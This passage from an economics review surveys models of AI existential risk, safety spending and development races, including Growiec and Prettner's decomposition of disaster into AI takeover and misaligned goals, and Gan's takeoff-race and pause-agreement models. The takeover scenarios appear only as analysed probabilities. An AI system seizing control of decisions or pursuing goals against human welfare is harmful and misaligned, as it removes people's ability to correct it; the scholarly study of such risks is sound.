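Caring more about the distant future can make a planner accept either less risk or more. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7 to 3 percent. But if AI also halves mortality, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. The increase is partly because Jones's planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive, and longer lives mean a larger population. In the simplest version, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, so a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction.

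Many people would reject that gamble. One reason, which Jones identifies, is that a 10 percent chance of human extinction can seem worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. The model treats it as no worse, so anyone who disagrees would set lower limits than those in the table.

### Waiting to learn

The planner in these examples knows how dangerous AI is and can't make it safer. Jones acknowledges that delaying AI while safety improves may be better. Uncertainty is another reason to delay. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast to adopt a technology with large benefits and large costs. According to Jones, they show that delay can be best when the costs are hard to reverse.

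A made-up example shows why irreversibility matters. A technology is worth 100 if society adopts it now and 80 if society waits ten years, but there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case adopting it does permanent damage of 500. Adopting now has a positive expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, but if ten years of testing would reveal the danger, waiting is better, at 0.9 × 80 = 72. If society could instead withdraw a dangerous technology after losing only 20, adopting now would be worth 88, which is more than waiting.

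Sometimes people can discover the danger only by using the technology. Waiting then teaches them nothing and is worth only 32, compared with 40 for full adoption. Suppose instead that society uses the technology in a tenth of the economy for the first ten years, and this is enough to reveal the danger. If the damage is also a tenth as large, this slow start is worth about 69. The argument for gradual adoption therefore applies to dangers that grow with use, such as fraud or accidents, but not to an AI that could cause the whole disaster from one data centre.

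### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that AI will arrive regardless and lets the planner pay to make it less dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the yearly US GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

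How much of that sum is worth spending depends on what the money achieves. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the planner's best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 1.8 percent.

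Jones's main example assumes that spending works better than this. It assumes that AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a total of one year's GDP would halve the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

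This result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 draft appears to count one year of lost consumption but the safety gained from ten years of spending. If the planner pays for all ten years, even the first 1 percent of GDP costs $8,500 per person and buys safety worth about $3,400.

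The same problem affects Jones's 10 million simulations with varied settings, in which the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP and is zero in a third of cases. There is still a case for spending a lot. With the costs corrected, the first 1 percent of GDP is worth spending once the risk exceeds about 2.5 percent, and the median estimate in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites is 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. It would also be worth spending at lower risks if the planner gave future generations enough weight. The most important unknown is whether spending can reduce the risk at all, and Jones's values for that effect are assumed rather than measured.

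### When standing still is dangerous

In Jones's first model, switching the AI off ends the danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a world that already faces a state risk from technologies such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, which would remain even if technological development stopped. If the hazard stays constant at any level above zero, disaster is eventually certain.

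Suppose humanity must pass through a stretch of technological development with a hazard of 1 percent a year before it reaches safety. If this takes 50 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 39 percent. At twice the speed, it takes 25 years and the probability is 22 percent. If progress stops halfway, the hazard continues indefinitely, and the probability of disaster within 230 years of the stop is 90 percent.

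Faster progress reduces risk here because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. This holds only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise disaster is certain at any speed, so speeding up doesn't change its probability, though it may bring it sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting safety is that richer societies will pay more for it. In their model, a planner can give up consumption to lower the hazard, and once it starts doing so, it chooses the amount that satisfies

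c^(1−γ) = β × hazard × value of the future.

The left side is the satisfaction lost by giving up a small fraction of consumption, and β measures how strongly that sacrifice lowers the hazard. With γ = 1.5, the left side halves each time consumption quadruples. The value of the future doesn't fall as society gets richer, so the hazard must at least halve too. The result is an existential risk Kuznets curve, named after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as a country develops. Societies accept new dangers while they are poor because they badly need the consumption, then give up some consumption to remove those dangers once they are rich.

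Humanity has a chance of surviving forever in this model only if γ is greater than 1. With log utility (γ = 1), the left side stays at 1 however rich people become. The hazard then falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, so the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

Expecting growth may also lead a planner to spend more on safety now, because a richer future gives it more to lose.

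In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of long-run survival is 65 percent. A sudden jump ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, so speed helps in this example, but only slightly.

### When speed adds to the danger

The case for speed is weaker if the danger comes from developing new technology, which is a transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard proportional to speed^ζ, where ζ is a number that the modeller chooses. Going faster also means spending less time on each step, so if safety policy stays the same, the total risk from a given stretch of progress is proportional to

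speed^(ζ−1).

Doubling the speed halves the total risk if ζ = 0, leaves it unchanged if ζ = 1, and doubles it if ζ = 2. The last case would apply if experiments were more dangerous when run side by side than one after another, for example because safety researchers needed to study each AI system before the next one arrived. In a January 2025 presentation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that faster growth may lower the risk even when ζ is above 1, because it can lead the planner to choose stricter safety policy.

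In a made-up example that combines the two kinds of danger, a stretch of progress at the current speed has a cumulative hazard of 0.04 from existing technology and 0.16 from new development, with ζ = 2 for the latter.

| Speed | Hazard from existing technology | Hazard from new development | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.40 | 0.016 | 34% |
| Half | 0.08 | 0.08 | 15% |
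| Current | 0.04 | 0.16 | 18% |
| Double | 0.02 | 0.32 | 29% |

The safest speed is half the current one, and both a near-stop and a sprint are riskier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the December revision of their paper that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk. This rules out permanent stagnation as the safest policy, but it doesn't show that the current speed is too slow.

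The safety case for delaying AI depends on whether the delay would avoid more risk than it adds. At the 0.1 percent annual hazard in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, waiting ten years adds about 1 percentage point of risk. If AI carries a 10 percent transition risk, the delay makes up for this once it lowers that risk to about 9 percent. People who think AI is dangerous and that time would help can therefore accept the whole theory and still want a slowdown.

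The result also assumes that all technologies speed up together, so it does not cover a race that speeds up AI but not the methods for controlling it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on a fixed timetable. The hazard is the level of technology divided by the square of elapsed time. If technology grows with the square root of time, humanity survives with a probability of 14 percent. If it grows with time to the power 1.5, disaster is certain. Safety also advances at a fixed rate in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, which is one reason their firms can gain by slowing down.

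### When the AI is in charge

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a revision of a 2025 paper, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider an AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy. They argue that very fast growth requires this, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. In their model, the planner can't get the full benefit of AI without giving up control.

They calculate the disaster probability from four others: p₁, that AI able to do all human work arrives; p₂, that it then takes over; p₃, that its goals conflict with human welfare; and p₄, that its goals start out good but it can't correct them when circumstances change. The total is

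p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

If all four probabilities are one half, the formula gives 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner stress that these probabilities are rough guesses, so the formula is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling who is right. Two people who both put the probability of disaster at 20 percent may disagree about how likely AI is to take over or to have good goals, and their views would call for different precautions.

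The fourth probability covers a disaster long after the takeover. An AI might pursue a measure of welfare that leaves out something people need, or fail to detect that growth is slowly poisoning the environment. It might also stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

Growiec and Prettner then ask how much danger a planner would accept if AI raised growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, their answers are:

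| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | If extinction is certain, earliest acceptable date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

The preferred risk aversion is 1.5, which is in line with most estimates from individual behaviour. If the hazard keeps growing with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with that risk aversion would accept almost no risk of disaster.

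These limits are far stricter than Jones's mainly because Growiec and Prettner place a much higher value on life, not because of risk aversion. They score death as zero and use GATE's formula for satisfaction, so the value of life depends on the unit of consumption. They describe one unit as a subsistence minimum, but the numbers in their tables fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 units, which looks like a yearly figure in dollars. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six years in Jones's model. Putting Jones's value into the same calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 16 percent, so the 0.28 percent figure depends mostly on an arbitrary choice of units.

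The estimate of what safety is worth holds up better. With log utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, and using Jones's value of life lowers this only to 80 percent. The sacrifice is also smaller than it sounds, because in an economy that grows by 30 percent a year, consuming 87.5 percent less means being seven years behind.

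### A planner has no rivals

In all these models, the decision-maker counts the whole loss from a disaster and can stop the danger through its own restraint. In Jones's example with γ = 2, the planner switches the AI off after 4.5 years and nobody else switches one on. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a richer planner spends more on safety because it values everything that a disaster would destroy. A company that spent the same amount would get only part of the benefit and might fall behind a rival that spent less.

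Jones writes that AI companies' actions have "huge externalities", and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient. Growiec and Prettner think a few political leaders or company heads will probably make the decision in practice. These people may fear extinction less than most, or feel forced by competition to take the risk. The planner models therefore can't predict which risks rival developers would take, only which would be worth taking.

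## What happens when rivals are put into a growth model with risk?

Jones ended a July 2025 presentation on AI safety spending with questions that can't be answered with a planner model, including how to think about race dynamics and how to make AI companies count the risks they impose on others. Answering them requires a model in which AI capability raises output, so that developers gain from progress. The danger has to depend on developers' speed and care, and each developer's payoff has to depend on who leads. The modeller also has to find an equilibrium among a few developers, which is harder than finding one planner's best plan.

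Some recent papers include only part of this combination. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that invest too much because they are competing for most of the market, but the harm it considers is a financial bust. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes a race between two economies, in which each economy's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Alignment work slows capability, so both economies do as little of it as they can. This conclusion is almost an assumption, because the formula for security doesn't subtract anything for a misaligned AI.

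### Why the combination is hard to solve

When two developers compete over time, each one's best plan depends on how the other would respond in every situation they might reach. *GATE* avoids this problem by using a single planner. Users can add an "R&D wedge", which makes research less productive, to imitate a market in which companies capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. The wedge can represent companies investing too little, but not racing each other.

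Even a complete list of what each developer would do may not determine what happens. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which two firms start below the safety threshold. Both race at full speed except when they are exactly at the threshold, where they slow to match its pace. Once they reach it, they could stay on it forever, or they could pass straight through, because slowing down for a single instant has no effect on capability. The same strategies therefore allow both a safe history and a dangerous one, and Fudenberg and Koh need extra rules to deal with this.

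Modellers simplify these problems to keep them manageable. Fudenberg and Koh assume two firms, exponential profits and safety that advances at a fixed rate. Gan holds each company's research share constant and fixes its safety effort. Currie's draft student thesis from February 2026 lets each developer choose only once.

### A race inside Jones's model

Currie puts the 2013 race into the growth model from Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*. Two developers each choose an amount of AI use, a, which Jones measures in years. The winner's choice multiplies its consumption by exp(ga), and everyone survives with probability exp(−δa), where g is growth and δ is the hazard. The loser faces the same danger but consumes a fraction b less than the winner. With log utility, the expected payoffs are

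winner: exp(−δa) × (6 + ga)

loser: exp(−δa) × (6 + ga + log(1 − b))

One developer starts ahead by Δ, so the follower must use Δ more AI to overtake it. The leader wins ties. Currie's calculation also implicitly assumes that catching up adds danger but no consumption. This makes sense if catching up only brings the follower to where the leader began.

Take g = 0.1, δ = 0.01, b = 0.3 and Δ = 1.8. Under Jones's stopping rule, a planner would choose a = 40. Suppose the leader does the same. The follower can expect 6.46 if it accepts defeat and 6.58 if it overtakes, so it might choose 42. The leader can then win with 40.2, the follower goes slightly higher, and so on. The escalation ends when the follower no longer gains by overtaking:

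6 + ga = −log(1 − b) / (1 − exp(−δΔ)).

The right side is 0.357/0.0178, or 20, which gives a = 140. The leader uses just enough AI to deter the follower, because any more would add danger without improving its position. If the planner's level of 40 were enough to deter the follower, the leader would choose 40.

At a = 140, the chance of survival is 25 percent, compared with 67 percent under the planner. The draft misprints these figures as 0.25 and 0.67 percent. It also swaps the two cases of the follower's best response. By its own formulas, the follower overtakes when the leader uses less than 140, not more.

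The leader can expect a payoff of 4.9 and the follower 4.8, whereas both would get 6 if AI didn't exist. If the leader could bind itself to stay out of the race, the follower would choose 41.8 and the leader's expected payoff would rise to 6.35. Without a binding promise, this outcome wouldn't hold, because the leader could win by choosing 40 once the follower had settled on 41.8.

If both developers choose at the same time, the equilibrium isn't unique, although Currie says it is. It is also an equilibrium for the leader to choose 200 and the follower 201.8. The leader would lose if it chose any less, and the follower is no worse off for being reckless because it loses anyway. As in the 2013 race with public information, there are many equilibria, and the one at 140 is the safest.

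### How large a lead is enough?

The race is efficient, meaning that the leader makes the planner's choice, if

g/δ ≥ −log(1 − b) / (1 − exp(−δΔ)).

The left side is what a planner gains from a small extra risk, and the right side is what the follower gains by taking the risk of overtaking. With these settings, the leader needs a lead of at least 3.6. The approximation b/g gives 3.

The required lead depends on how badly the winner treats the loser. Currie bases b partly on the aftermath of the Second World War, since Japan's GDP per person in 1980 was about 77 percent of America's. This is weak evidence about how the winner of a race to AGI would behave. If the loser expected to consume 90 percent less than the winner, the required lead would be 26. A disaster would then be practically certain with a lead of 1.8.

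The result also depends on the assumption about catching up. If the follower's extra AI use raised its consumption too, the leader would need a lead of about 29 instead of 3.6. With a lead of 1.8, AI use would rise from 140 to 239 and the chance of survival would fall to 9 percent. The draft doesn't justify this assumption, although the assumption matters more than most of the parameters the draft discusses.

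### Wealth as a brake on racing

The most distinctive result in Currie's draft is that growing wealth eventually makes racing unattractive. In the 2013 model's terms, wealth lowers enmity. Losing means consuming 30 percent less, which under log utility lowers the follower's satisfaction by 0.357 units however rich it is. A disaster takes away all its satisfaction, which is 6 today, 10 at the planner's choice and 20 at a = 140. Losing is 6 percent as bad as a disaster today, but only 1.8 percent as bad at a = 140. At that point, overtaking would also cut the follower's chance of survival by 1.8 percent, so the follower stops racing.

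The same force leads the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model to spend more on safety as society gets richer. Currie's race suggests the force can also restrain selfish rivals. It can't appear in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm's next step raises its profit by the same percentage however much it already earns.

But with log utility, this brake takes effect far too late. By a = 140, consumption has risen about 1.2 million times, so an American who consumes $40,000 a year today would consume about $48 billion. The brake takes effect much sooner if extra consumption loses its value faster. The table applies Currie's formulas to the two levels of risk aversion, γ, that Jones uses most.

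| Leader's advantage (Δ) | AI use, γ = 1 | Disaster probability, γ = 1 | AI use, γ = 2 | Disaster probability, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 298 | 95% | 18 | 17% |
| 1.8 | 140 | 75% | 13 | 12% |
| 3 | 61 | 45% | 8 | 8% |
| No rival | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |

With risk aversion of γ = 2 and a lead of 1.8, the follower gives up once consumption has risen 3.6 times. Risk aversion affects the probability of disaster more than competition does. Raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers that probability from 75 to 12 percent, while removing the rival lowers it only to 33 percent.

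Faster growth also makes the race less dangerous, because both developers become rich after using less AI. If g doubles to 0.2 in the log-utility example, AI use falls from 140 to 70 and the chance of survival rises from 25 to 50 percent. The race is then efficient, but partly because the planner now accepts more risk, choosing 70 instead of 40. Acemoglu and Lensman found a related effect without a race. In their model, faster growth can make it best to adopt a technology more slowly, if the damage from a disaster is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

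A more dangerous technology can make Currie's race safer too. Doubling the hazard to 2 percent raises the chance of survival from 25 to 44 percent, though a planner facing that hazard wouldn't use the AI at all. Currie concludes that public awareness of AI risk could be especially valuable, since developers hold back only from dangers they know about.

A follower poorer than the leader is less cautious, because a poor developer will risk more for extra consumption. When Currie adds this to the model, a larger lead still usually makes the race safer, unless the follower is so poor that falling further behind makes it desperate enough to take more risk.

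Currie doubts that wealth would stop a real race, and expects developers to be deterred mainly because each further step is more dangerous than the last. The draft also points out that China would probably keep racing even if the United States promised enough growth for everyone. The wealth effect depends on the loser getting a fixed share of a growing total, and a country that thinks the winner will dominate or destroy it does not expect to receive that share.

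### Deterring a rival with safety

In Currie's second model, each developer divides its output among consumption, computing power and safety. The first to accumulate enough computing power builds AGI. The formula for how safety spending reduces risk comes from Jones's work on how much to spend on reducing AI risk. The leader chooses first, and the follower pays 1.6 times as much for computing power, a figure based on America's advantage over China.

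The leader can now deter the follower in two ways. It can buy more computing power, which makes overtaking more expensive, or spend more on safety, which makes losing less bad for the follower. Suppose a good outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 0.7 to the loser, and the follower expects a net 0.45 from racing. If the leader's AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe, losing is worth 0.42, so the follower races. At 65 percent, losing is worth 0.455, so it stays out.

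As a result, the leader may spend more than a planner would on both capability and safety. Disaster is still more likely than under a planner, because AGI arrives sooner and leaves less time for safety research to work. Currie finds these results numerically for one main set of assumed values, including a 90 percent chance of disaster if nobody spends anything on safety. They therefore show what can happen in such a race, but not how likely it is.

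Currie concludes that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China, because sales would shrink the US lead. The model makes that conclusion hard to avoid, since the follower can only race or give up. It leaves out bargains like the one Stafford and Trager studied, which require that the follower not be too far behind. This version also fixes growth after AGI, so racing no longer makes anyone richer, and wealth no longer slows the race.

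### When to release a model

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, also starts from Jones's planner but asks when two competing firms would release their systems. In Qi's example, a system's quality after t units of time is 1 − exp(−t), and releasing it does harm equal to exp(−2t), so waiting makes it better and safer. The first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market. Future payoffs lose value at 10 percent per unit of time.

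A firm with no competition would release at time 2.40, and a planner who counted the harm to the public would wait until 2.64. With a rival, the first release comes at 0.38, when quality is 32 percent of its maximum instead of 93 percent. At that point, 70 percent of the market with a poor product is worth as much as 30 percent with a good product released at 2.40. Almost all the haste comes from the advantage of being first rather than from ignoring the harm. A tax equal to the harm therefore delays the first release only to 0.78, while a minimum quality standard can delay it to the planner's date.

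Two of Qi's other claims don't follow from the model. Qi has both firms release at 0.38 and cites a cluster of four major releases in November 2025 as support. But if both released at 0.38, they would split the market and earn 0.15 each, while a firm that waited until 2.40 would earn 0.21. The formulas therefore predict one early release and one late one, not a cluster.

Qi also argues that a mandatory waiting period backfires, because firms would have to freeze their systems when they announced them and so would announce earlier, with worse systems. However, the delay reduces the value of leading and of following by the same proportion, so it cancels out in Qi's own equation and the firms still announce at 0.38. The public then gets the same system later.

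Qi presents the model as Jones's planner problem with competition added, but it contains no economic growth and no chance of extinction. The danger comes from unfinished products, so a more capable system is always safer, while people who fear a loss of control expect the opposite. Choi and colleagues, who also contrast their model with Jones's, more carefully analyze the choice between going first and waiting, but their model has no extinction either.

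## What happens when rivals are put into an AI takeoff model?

Gan models a takeoff period in which AI speeds up its own development, unlike in Currie's and Qi's models. Several AI companies, which Gan calls labs, compete for one commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Gan compares how fast they go with how fast they would go under a common rule.

### One lab's path through the takeoff

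A lab's compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does. The lab divides it among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, the same as the reference split in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

Capability is a number that rises from 0, when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows at a speed proportional to

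10^capability × √(research compute).

Quadrupling a lab's research compute doubles its speed, and the best AI makes research ten times as fast as the starting AI does. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months. Over that time compute grows eightfold, which makes research 2.8 times as fast, and better AI multiplies this by ten, so research ends up 28 times as fast as it began. Because of this acceleration, a lab needs 15 months to get halfway and three more to finish.

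If a lab keeps its research share at x throughout, the takeoff lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 / x).

Halving the share of compute that a lab puts into research from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff only from 18 to 22 months, because a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each level. Even a lab that puts in 0.06 percent finishes in 69 months, by which time its compute has grown about 2,900-fold.

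### What a month's delay is worth

The hazard rate at any moment is

(state risk + transition risk × speed) × exp(−safety knowledge).

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan assumes that state risk and transition risk each supply half of the danger at full speed. Both rise steeply with capability. At full speed, the model's hazard rate climbs from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

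Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later model safer. A year of research at the usual 5 percent of compute cuts all later hazard by 64 percent. Delay gives this knowledge more time to grow, but it also exposes the lab to the hazard at each level of capability for longer.

Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net fall in cumulative hazard when labs take one month longer. At full speed, the extra knowledge lowers the hazard by 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by 0.026, so V is about 0.083. The cumulative hazard at full speed is 1.39, so a month's delay lowers the probability of disaster from 75 to about 73 percent. V shrinks as labs slow down because less danger is left to remove.

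### When does a lab accept the delay?

In an example with three equal labs, each has a business worth 1 whether or not it wins, plus a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 3, so each has an expected 2 at stake. One lab considers arriving a month later than the other two.

Gan sets the discount rate at 3 percent a year, so the delay costs the lab 0.25 percent of its stake in lost time. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning. A month's head start multiplies a lab's odds by exp(κ), where κ measures how sensitive the contest is to arrival dates. With κ = 0.075, the delay lowers the lab's chance by

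κ × 1/3 × 2/3 = 1.7 percentage points.

With a prize of 3, that loss is worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of the lab's stake. The lab therefore loses 2.75 percent in total by delaying.

In return, everyone's stake is more likely to survive. But this lab produces only a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes a third of V. It accepts the delay if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so V must be at least 8.25 percent.

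Now let there be N labs with a discount rate of r, and let π be the prize's share of the industry's total value, which is one half in the example. The same steps give

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N,

and multiplying by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Racing labs settle at the speed where this holds. Under a common rule, all the labs arrive a month later together. Nobody's chance of winning changes, and the industry gets the whole of V. The only cost is the lost time, so the labs should keep slowing down until

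V = r,

or 0.25 percent a month. A racing lab requires 33 times as large a reduction in danger before it will accept the same delay.

### How much slower is a common rule?

The table gives the results for three labs. "No contest" means a lottery awards the prize, so speed doesn't help a lab win. "No externality" means each lab counts all the hazard from its own research instead of a third of it.

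| | V at which labs stop slowing down | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, no externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff and ignores the public's losses. It is close to a moratorium: for the first 58 months, a lab that follows it devotes less compute to research than a racing lab does on its first day. The labs accept this because they are very patient, with a discount rate of 3 percent a year. At 9 percent, the common rule would stop at V = 0.75 percent, which means 55 months and a disaster probability of 12 percent.

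The 6 percent also depends on when the delay occurs. By Gan's formulas, labs following the common rule take 64 months to get halfway, then less than five months to cover the dangerous second half, which would take three months at full speed. In the model, the rule works because safety research on weak AI protects just as well against strong AI. If much of that early knowledge became obsolete, the rule would achieve far less. The AI Futures Project prefers delay late in the takeoff for a similar reason.

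### A rival abroad

Sixty-nine months is a long time to hold back if a foreign rival keeps going. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted. Gan therefore also calculates the best common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months. Under this rule, labs put 7.7 percent of their compute into research and finish in 30 months, with a disaster probability of 47 percent. Most of the benefit of a common rule requires a delay of much more than a year.

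*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country to the same takeoff model. The rival starts six months behind, and 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, that source shrinks as the gap closes, so the rival takes 12 months to catch up rather than six. While the rival races, some limits on the leader's own labs raise the worldwide probability of disaster. A cap on monthly risk does this because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when the rival can catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

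Both countries can gain by pausing together, but the agreement gets harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes research later can advance faster. If the leader stayed paused, the trailing country could catch up in 12 months by resuming at the start, but in less than six by resuming after two years. The leader then has less time to respond, and deterring secret research takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Even 32 months is much shorter than the 51 months of delay under the common rule for labs.

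### Is the contest responsible for 91 percent of the gap, or 39?

Racing raises the disaster probability from 6 to 75 percent. Gan measures how much of this increase comes from the contest by removing the contest and the hazard externality one at a time.

Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the 69-point gap. If Gan removes the externality first, the probability falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, which is only 39 percent of the gap.

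The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that bears a third of the hazard it creates requires three times as large a V to justify the same loss from delay. The contest raises that loss elevenfold, from 0.25 to 2.75 percent. Together they raise the required V by a factor of 3 × 11 = 33, in either order. Adding only the contest to the common rule raises the disaster probability by 27 points, and adding only the externality raises it by 6. The other 36 points appear only when both are present, so they can't be attributed to either force alone. Gan also gives the average of the two orders, 65 percent, but this divides the joint effect equally between the two forces.

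The individual rows of the table are more useful for policy. If the labs agreed to split the prize equally, none would gain by going faster, and the disaster probability would fall to 12 percent. A charge that made each lab account for all the danger from its own research would lower it only to 33 percent. Both figures would change with the assumed danger. When Gan refits the model to a disaster probability of 25 percent at full speed, the contest's share of the gap falls to 69 percent if Gan removes the contest first and to 20 percent if Gan removes it second.

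### More labs or fewer

| Labs | V at which labs stop slowing down | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Adding a lab gives each of the others one more rival to take the prize from, and it makes each lab responsible for a smaller part of the shared hazard. Both changes make labs race harder. With four labs, they spend all their compute on research and safety and leave none for customers. No real company would do this, but a lab's payoff in the model excludes customer revenue during the takeoff.

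Going from three labs to two in this table removes the third lab's compute, whereas a merger would transfer it to the remaining labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of compute among the firms. Gan also scales down each lab's hazard as the number of labs grows, so extra labs add no danger unless they change how fast everyone goes.

If each lab's hazard stays the same instead, adding labs increases the danger directly but doesn't always make them race harder. Gan's formula gives a required V of 7.5 percent for both two labs and five, so each lab puts about 35 percent of its compute into research in either case. The probability of disaster is about 56 percent with two labs and 87 percent with five. Adding labs increases the danger in both versions, but for different reasons.

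### One lab slows down alone

If one of the three labs cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of disaster falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is about a quarter of the drop when all three labs follow the rule. If one lab makes a milder cut, to 10 percent, the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

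The rivals slow down a little because the cautious lab has practically left the contest. Each rival now has about an even chance of winning, so it has more to lose in a disaster, and a month's head start raises its stake by a slightly smaller percentage.

The lab's own payoff shows why it wouldn't volunteer. On the scale where each lab has 2 at stake, Gan's formulas give these expected payoffs:

| What the lab does | Rivals race | Rivals keep to the common rule |
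|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the common rule | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| Races | 0.48 (50% research) | 2.7 (5% research) |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab earns more than three times as much under the common rule as in the race, but gains by breaking the rule whatever the others do. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

That conclusion depends on each lab choosing one research share for the whole takeoff, with no way to react to what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, and voluntary pacing is possible because they can respond when a rival speeds up. In Gan's model, a lab that breaks its promise keeps its advantage for years while its rivals stay at 0.06 percent, which no attentive rival would do. The table therefore applies better to pledges that nobody can check than to pledges that inspectors monitor.

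### What if the labs published everything?

In Gan's ideal version of open source, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all the labs advance together. A lab that does more research brings everyone's arrival forward equally and gains no advantage over its rivals. Its extra research also raises a hazard that applies equally to the progress it shares with them. Each lab therefore weighs the full danger of its work against the full benefit, and the labs choose the same total research as under the common rule.

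The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning when it proposes that labs publish the safety research they do to meet a compulsory minimum. Publication removes the temptation to disguise capability research as safety work, because the lab would be paying for results that its competitors could also use.

Gan lists several reasons why real open source would fall short. A lab that delays publication has a head start during the delay, and labs can keep some of their research private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, but the model includes only domestic labs. This last problem seems the most serious. If the danger comes from anyone who runs or extends a powerful system, universal publication adds competitors outside the agreement, and the 6 percent figure no longer applies.

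### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four safeguards: internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and contains nothing about how fast companies develop AI.

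In December the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Gan finds that the Accord would not slow the race. It does not change the discount rate, the contest or the number of labs, so racing labs still stop slowing down at a V of 8.3 percent. Turning the four layers into law would make them compulsory, but each lab would still choose its own speed.

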